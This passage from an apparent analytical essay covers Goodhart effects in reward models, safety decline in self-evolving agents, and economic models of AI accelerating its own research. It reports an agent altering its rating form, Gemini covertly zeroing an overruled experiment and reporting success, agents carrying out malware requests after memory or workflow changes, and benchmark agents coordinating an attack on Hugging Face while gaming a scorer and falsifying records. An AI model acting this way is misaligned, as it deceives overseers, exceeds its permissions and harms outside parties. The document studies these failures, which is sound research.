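As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the theory, selection remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This may well be true of the benefits of inventions, since one vaccine can do more good than thousands of ordinary products. If so, a very high score would often reflect a very good option.

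Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers first use people's judgements to train a reward model, which scores outputs. They then train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an output.

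This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A model could raise its chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 and otherwise behave as before. This would add at least 10 to its average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.00016, while its usefulness would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they think ordinary training is more likely to move the model far from the original, in which case its usefulness might still rise.

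They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model's scores on 30,000 random strings looked roughly normally distributed. The other model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random strings, but its scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model also looked roughly normal. A search for inputs with enormous scores found only inputs with modest scores, which the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce. This is decent evidence that both models have light tails, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and future sources of reward may behave differently.

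How a system searches also matters. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the severe failure for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. For these rewards, the expected score grows no faster than a power of log n, which limits how extreme scores become but doesn't guarantee that the outputs are good. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) recommends selecting cautiously when high scores have a long tail and taking the top-scoring output when high scores are rare.

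Bounding the reward would also prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it causes problems where very large gains or losses can really occur. A trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Errors that depend on what they measure

The results on light tails assume that errors are unrelated to true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that enough optimisation against a reward model lowers true performance, which independent light-tailed errors could not explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with high errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

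Kwa and colleagues give an example of how little it takes for further selection to stop helping. V has a standard normal distribution. For options with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The measure is right on average at every level of quality, and neither V nor the error has a heavy tail. But a score above 6 needs either a V above 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or a mediocre option with a large error, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre. They put the limit of expected V at 0, while direct calculation gives 1 because the better mediocre options need slightly smaller errors, but further selection stops helping in both cases.

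It can also do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow true value and error to be normal and correlated. With a for the variance of V, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, the true value of a high-scoring option is on average the following share of its score:

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They state the result for a greater than b, which guarantees a positive share. When errors vary more than true value does, the share can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −1/4, so true value is a quarter of a point lower for each extra point of score. But that measure would be bad from the start, and ordinary testing would probably expose it.

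The alignment argument needs a measure that works at first and fails later. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how normal scores can produce one. Correct answers have a higher average score, μ_c against μ_w for wrong answers, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, with standard deviation σ_w greater than σ_c. In a small sample the higher average wins. In a large one the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

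n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000, so a measure could pass every test on a few hundred candidates and still fail on a few thousand.

Gui and colleagues generalise this. If normally distributed errors vary most at one level of true value, extreme selection ends up choosing options at that level, even if it is below average. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the measure still had a ranking accuracy of about 83%, so good overall accuracy does not rule out bad choices among the highest-scoring options.

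Studies of real reward models disagree about how often choosing the highest-scoring answers gives worse results. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in code generation, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. In the worst case, taking the top scorer of 32 answers instead of a random one lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points. They call such failures rare. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and Yano and colleagues take this as a sign that decline is frequent. Pool size may explain part of the difference, since unusual wrong answers have far more chances to appear among 10,000 answers than among 32.

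### How much optimisation the argument needs

Gui and colleagues show that the result of choosing the best of n options depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the scores. Suppose the measure fails only for the top one in 10,000 options. A search of 100 options has about a 1% chance of including one of these, a search of 10,000 has about a 63% chance, and a search of 100,000 will almost certainly include one. Good results from a smaller search are therefore weak evidence about a larger one. Some failures may also appear only in searches too large to matter in practice. In one of their simulations with a mildly heavy tail, true value was still rising at 512 options, although in theory it must eventually fall.

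These experiments all take more draws from a fixed source, whereas a system that invents things changes the source. Before the support agent had access to the rating form, it could not have drawn the option of altering the form, however many draws it took. Afterwards, it had three actions to compare and needed hardly any optimisation to choose the worst. A long search is necessary when bad options with high scores are rare among those the system considers, but a single permission or discovery can make one easy to find. Results from fixed sources can therefore understate the danger, but they can also overstate it, because a new source may contain many more good options.

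Heavy tails are neither necessary nor quite sufficient for Arbital's condition. Altering the form is harmful because it raises the rating while making the service worse, so the error depends on true value. Independent heavy-tailed errors only bring the outcome back to the average option. That wastes effort when the options are drafts of an email. But when they are ways of rearranging a power grid, the average option may be much worse than leaving the grid alone, and V would then fall below 0.

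## Data, code and memory that AI systems change for themselves

AI systems already add to the material that they or their successors learn from and work with. Models write text and training exercises. Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, write software and keep notes on past tasks. These changes are small compared with building cities or inventing contraceptives, but researchers can measure them and sometimes check whether the change itself made behaviour worse.

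### Training on what models wrote

A model trained on the web partly learns from text that earlier models wrote, but it is hard to say how much. Researchers usually run a sample of pages through a detector, a program that guesses whether a model wrote a passage. Let p be the true share of AI text. If the detector flags a fraction s of AI text and a fraction f of human text, the share of the sample it flags is

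ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages as AI-written. If it catches 95% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share is also about 20%. If it catches 80% and wrongly flags 15%, the true share is under 8%. There is also no agreed way to count a page that a person drafted and a model polished, so published estimates vary widely.

The effect on the next model depends on whether AI text replaces human writing or joins it. Take a very simple model that learns only the average of some quantity from n examples with variance σ². The first model learns from real examples, so its estimate has a variance of σ²/n. If each later model learns only from n examples that its predecessor generated, every generation adds a new error of the same size. After k generations the variance is

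kσ²/n

If each model instead learns from all the examples so far, real and generated, the newest batch contributes only 1/k of its own error. The variance is then

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which stays below 1.65σ²/n however long the process runs. After 20 generations, replacement has multiplied the original variance by 20, and accumulation has multiplied it by about 1.6.

Language models show a similar pattern. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided collapse when generated data accumulated alongside the original data. The web is closer to accumulation, because old human writing mostly stays online. In model collapse, a line of models shifts the distribution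 of its own training data, but this involves hardly any novelty, because the data become narrower and the damage comes from copying errors.

Self-training, in which a model sets its own exercises, is closer to invention. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with a method called Absolute-Zero. One model writes coding problems and then solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers, so the method needs no outside data. The researchers gave the models the same harmful requests before and after self-training, including 400 from a standard safety test, and every model became less safe. In a run of 200 training steps, checked every ten steps, the share of safe responses fell steadily. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

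They also tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

The self-written exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. The Absolute-Zero models faced the same requests before and after training, so new situations cannot explain their decline. Training had changed their parameters and made them less cautious. It isn't clear whether writing their own exercises contributed to this, because Shao and colleagues compared them with the original models rather than with models trained for equally long on human-written problems. They cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which ordinary extra training weakened a model's safety even when users didn't intend it. Some of the starting models had also not yet had the usual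 safety training, so they had less caution to lose.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

AI-written code can change AI development more directly, because companies use it to build their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

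The figure is the share of lines of code merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person typed. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

The share of lines that Claude writes does not measure its share of the thinking, because an engineer might tell Claude exactly what to build and then correct the result. Anthropic found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without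 AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

The company's second figure is meant to measure who directs the work. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records, then rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. None was at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

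Work records may miss decisions people made in conversation, which would make Claude's part look larger than it was. Both figures are self-reported, but Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company planned to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which could eventually allow an independent check.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude judged the sessions. Many Anthropic staff also think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but is now about as good. According to Mint, a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or at least 21,000. Neither the success rate nor the block rate shows whether Claude behaves worse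 on unfamiliar work, and the block rate is not given separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The method failed to generalise, and there was no sign that the agents' motives had changed.

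Research agents can also misbehave without having changed anything about themselves, so their misbehavior need not come from self-induced novelty. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI company whose staff had overruled an agent's objection to a training experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key numbers with zeros, let the training finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when asked directly. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. One other model intervened covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents do this in real work.

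### Agents that change their own memory, tools and workflow

An agent that keeps notes on past work can behave differently with the same parameters, θ. If it retrieves the notes M(x) from its memory for a task x, its output is

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

The agent's earlier work determines what M(x) contains, so part of each new input comes from the agent itself. Researchers can switch this self-generated distribution shift on and off.

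Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary software problems and let it summarise the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write malware while it could refer to those strategies. In a separate experiment, an automated search improved another agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, over 20 iterations on ordinary programming problems. In both experiments, they also tried adding a prompt that urged caution.

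| What changed | Response to malware requests | Before | After | After, with cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the improved workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three answers and a further step combined them or chose between them. That step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which for a malware request is often the more dangerous one. Detail had been a good proxy for quality on the ordinary problems used in the search. The result comes from one workflow and one underlying model, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

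Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which an agent had earned good ratings with some simple habit, then gave the agent a case where the habit was wrong. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The models gave unsafe responses in an average of 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without memory. Telling them to treat the memories as references rather than rules reduced the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories, these rates show how misleading memories can affect agents but don't measure how often agents acquire them.

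A simulation of 100 customer-service rounds was closer to ordinary use. The agent behaved safely for the first 50 rounds, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it offered refunds too freely.

To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went badly, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent applied it carelessly. The researchers did not compare these results with those of agents that did the second task from scratch, so the share due to reuse is unknown. One of their hand-made examples illustrates how an invention can be used beyond the setting it was made for. An agent wrote a tool to strip names and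 phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

These experiments don't show whether harmless experience alone can make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents built up memories only from harmless web or household tasks, then faced harmful requests in three safety tests. All seven models became less safe on all three tests. On one browser test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

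Zhao and colleagues then checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the decline in safety by removing the memories and padding the instructions to the same length. In this version of the browser test, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful requests with memories and 38% with padding. Across five models and two tests, padding changed the rate by no more than about three percentage points, so the content of the memories caused most of the decline. The researchers think this happened because the memories recorded how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. Retrieving more memories made the agent even less safe, and the decline continued in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

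This is the best evidence that a self-generated shift can make behaviour worse. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because the memories contained nothing inventive and the harmful requests were of familiar kinds. Zhao and colleagues also did not compare the agents' own memories with similar notes written by a person. If a human-written manual full of instructions for getting things done had the same effect, the one-sided content would be what matters, regardless of who wrote it.

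*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) studies skills, which are procedures an agent saves for reuse. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a routine that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks for an ordinary setup, a request that would be safe without the skill, and the agent follows the skill and leaks the files.

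In one study, researchers combined four agents with several methods of learning skills, making 21 combinations, and ran each through 525 tasks in 25 series. Each series alternated malicious and harmless tasks, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers wiped everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come through it. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning skills raised performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a developer who looked only at performance would often have approved the change.

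Mao and colleagues also built a filter that removes unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one. In one agent, the filter cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. All four agents ran on the same underlying model, so the results may not carry over to other models. The harmful procedures came from an attacker, and the agents' learning only made them persist.

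### A message board that agents made

In July 2026 agents changed their surroundings in a way that other agents then depended on. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July one of them started a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

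The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They hardly needed the answers, because within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had built no such check. Many of the agents could pass only by cheating, because their tasks mistakenly relied on a weakness that nobody could exploit.

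METR found that agents working together through the board reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and, when active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

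Agents with impossible tasks were already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another, so the board did not create that motive. This fits the pattern in which agents' motives stay the same while their options grow, since no single agent could have launched a coordinated attack by 700 agents. The social setting may also have affected motives. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, and at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. We can't tell from the incident how much the board changed agents' willingness to join, because agents already bent on cheating were the most likely to find it. A controlled experiment would give similar agents the same impossible tasks and let only a randomly chosen half communicate.

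METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that no important redaction went unmentioned. The broad account therefore seems sound, but the exact counts are less certain.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists a study in which unsafe practices spread between agents in a live setting. Neither collection shows how often such incidents occur, and any given incident may have nothing to do with environments that agents made.

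### Do released systems now accumulate ideas?

In January 2025, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* by Byrnes argued that publicly available models did not generate, select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. His main doubt was whether models could accumulate the ideas they selected. He wrote that a person who notices that a belief makes no sense can remove it from permanent memory, while a model at the time could keep such a correction only within its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, or until its developers trained it again.

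People can now install agents that keep corrections for longer. Hermes, one of the four that Mao and colleagues tested, has a built-in review that turns past work into new skills. In their notation, with L for the skill library, Q for a block of tasks, T for the record of what the agent did and E for the method of learning, each update is

L_{t+1} = E(L_t, Q_t, T_t)

The new library depends on the old one, so what the agent saves can build up. E determines what the agent saves or revises. The saved skills usually helped with harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues' filter also retires skills that prove harmful or useless, but it is a research tool rather than a standard feature.

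It is harder to judge how well models choose the next step. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful path, and asked models to propose what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared each proposal with the person's choice. It preferred the proposals of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the person's choice had already been strong, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The models seem to be getting better at avoiding bad research decisions, but their proposals were still well short of people's best decisions.

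An agent can also lose what it already knew as it accumulates new material. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lost some of their ability in algebra as they adapted to later subjects, and used their older skills less. A workflow that adapted to complex tasks became bloated and did worse on simple ones. A method designed to preserve earlier abilities reduced these losses, so they may be an engineering problem rather than a fixed limit.

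For a few days, the message board had all of Byrnes's ingredients, as agents proposed cheats, tested them, shared the results and built on one another's work. The episode is only partial evidence about released systems, because one of the models was internal to OpenAI. The agents' selection was also poor in an important respect. Three days after the board began, hundreds of them were attacking another company's systems because of a check that apparently did not exist.

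Byrnes's claim was reasonable when he made it, but it no longer describes the agents available in late 2026, which can generate, select and accumulate procedures, at least for bounded work where a test or a rating gives feedback. But Mao and colleagues' series lasted only 21 tasks, and in Anthropic's safety project people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Neither example shows an agent continuing to improve its ideas over months in a field without a clear score, which is what human researchers do and what Byrnes thought would matter most.

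## Accumulated resources and an economy reshaped by AI

Human researchers can work on one problem for years because somebody pays their salaries and buys their equipment. Long projects by AI agents also cost money. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, 800 hours of agents' work used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, $1 million would buy about 44,000 hours, roughly what 22 people work in a year.

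### From money to options

A firm can spend money on computing power to run copies of a model, and those copies can then earn more money or build or invent things. Suppose a firm sells its agents' work for $30 an hour and spends all the income on more computing at $22.50 per hour of work. Each round, it can run a third more hours than in the last, and after ten rounds it can run about 18 times as many as at the start. A real firm would eventually run short of customers at $30, or rivals would undercut it.

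A firm can also run more copies of an AI on the computing power it already has. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the feedback loop this can create. Once AI can fully automate AI research, better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. Capability gains raise the limit on what the researchers can do but don't add researchers, and in the paper's model, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

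Some options also require a minimum amount of resources. The attack on Hugging Face took hundreds of agents, and nobody can run a clinical trial or build a chip factory on a small budget. A system's good behaviour with few resources is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with many.

### Who holds the resources

If an AI system controls the money, for example through a trading account, it will spend that money according to its own motives, so the earlier argument about wider option sets applies directly.

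More often, the system's owner holds the money. The owner chooses the projects, and the system's motives influence the results through its work and advice. An owner who recognises a harmful option can refuse it, but this safeguard is weaker if the owner relies on the system to describe the options. An owner can also choose badly even when the AI is perfectly obedient. That wouldn't be an alignment failure, but the system would still have to work in the resulting conditions.

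Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investment pays for most of their spending. Investors can therefore expand a system's resources well before it earns anything, or cut them even when the system itself hasn't changed.

When many firms hold the resources, each decides only about its own share, so nobody chooses the total effect and perhaps nobody can refuse it.

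### A model of AI research that speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

where λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and φ how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. AI adds a loop, because greater efficiency produces more capable models, and more capable models add to R. With the number of human researchers and the supply of chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

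a × b × c > 1

Here a = λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, b is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in capability, and c is the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues put a at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 6.5, using a scale based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The condition then requires b to exceed about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported after the index had risen by 16 points, though they think fourfold is too high. The loop does not sustain itself on these figures, but they expect b to be rising.

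If λ = 1 and φ = 0, then a = 1 and A grows at a rate proportional to A^(bc), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − bc) times as long as the one before. In this example, the first doubling takes eight months.

| Doubling of efficiency | 9% gain per index point | 20% gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 11 months | 6.5 months |
| Third | 14 months | 5.3 months |
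| Fourth | 19 months | 4.3 months |
| Fifth | 25 months | 3.5 months |

With a 9% gain, AI still helps, but progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips. With a 20% gain, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 43 months. No real process can do that, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration.

The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the value of a. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs only tripled, a would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the current gain. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, a is lower and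 the threshold higher.

More capable systems also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These economic loops strengthen the research loop, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to work more slowly and have not yet estimated them.

AI can take over ordinary labour as well as research. If machines did every task, output would be Y = BK, where K is the stock of machines and B is output per machine. If a share s of output is invested and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, K grows at the rate sB − δ. Growth is 3% a year when s = 20%, δ = 5% and B = 0.4, which are realistic values for a present-day economy. Doubling B raises growth to 11%, and doubling it again raises growth to 27%. Today, there are eventually too few people to work with extra machines, but full automation would remove that limit. According to Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of full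 automation, automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so.

### A century of progress in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the cognitive labour AI models can supply grows more than twentyfold a year. Even at half that rate, they expect it to overtake the labour of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within ten years. Twentyfold growth every two years does compound to 3.2 millionfold in a decade. They therefore think rapid progress doesn't depend on AI improving its own algorithms or on companies buying ever more chips.

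*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many research sectors in which progress in one aids progress in others. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years.

Both forecasts depend on how far abundant AI thinking can make up for shortages of other things. For example, a drug researcher with a million AI assistants may still have to wait two years to see whether patients relapse.

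### Tasks that stay slow

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their model around this problem. Their total output combines the output Y_i of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Here σ is below 1, so every task is essential. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. If the second task stays at 2 units, even unlimited amounts of the first would only raise the total to 2.

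Now suppose AI does some tasks in unlimited quantities, and that those tasks currently account for a share s of costs. If the output of the other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, 33% of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
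| Almost everything, 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, at which unlimited AI in a third of the economy adds less than a fifth to output. The same formula gives a rough test of Forethought's claim, which requires research to go ten times faster. Unlimited AI would have to cover 99.5% of research costs if σ is 0.3, 90% if it is 0.5, and 54% if it is 0.75. Nobody knows which value fits research. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers and experimental computing substitute for each other in AI companies was inconclusive.

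The table probably understates the gains, because workers whose tasks AI took over could move to the slow tasks. If they and their equipment were just as useful there, the slow tasks' output in the second row would rise by half, and the gain would increase from 19% to about 78%. Many would be less useful, but some would surely help.

History gives the bottleneck argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after that year. The figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to measure the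 pace of automation, and because other plausible values of σ give estimates from 57% to over 100%.

But these figures also explain the optimism about AI. In their account, most growth came from moving new tasks to machines, and a general AI might move tasks much faster than earlier machines did. In their model, growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did and no task stays with people for good. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks even their fastest case is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with their 13%. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

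Checking AI's work may be the last task that remains slow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, would still hold everything back. But people can skip checking in a way they can't skip wiring a building. A firm under pressure might check less, and growth would then speed up because oversight had weakened.

The world could become unfamiliar even if the economy grew slowly. Contraceptive pills changed family life without becoming a large part of the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. Growth forecasts are therefore a better guide to how rich people will become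 than to how soon AI systems will meet conditions they weren't trained on.

### What firms reported in 2026

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, so earlier figures are not comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. The actual share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that by August 2026 AI use in the same survey ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms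 to more than a third of the largest.

If the share rose by four percentage points every six months, as firms expected, it would take four years to go from 18% to 50%, though adoption of a new technology often speeds up before it levels off. Use is already wider among individuals. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work.

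The effects on business results are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, those executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

In 2026 AI was changing the wider economy far more slowly than the fast forecasts describe. Those forecasts could still be right, because they concern AI that can replace researchers, and a feedback loop that grows exponentially has small effects until shortly before its effects become large. Change was much faster inside AI companies. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already wrote most of the code. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than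 in work that is hard to verify. If they are right, the first large changes that AI systems make to their own conditions will probably be in software.

### Markets run by AI agents

Firms that adopt AI agents will increasingly deal with other firms' agents, and few tests of a single system cover these interactions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study them. Each customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay, while each business's agent answered questions and made offers. The customers wanted meals from Mexican restaurants or work done by building contractors. All the customers and businesses were invented, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

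A customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

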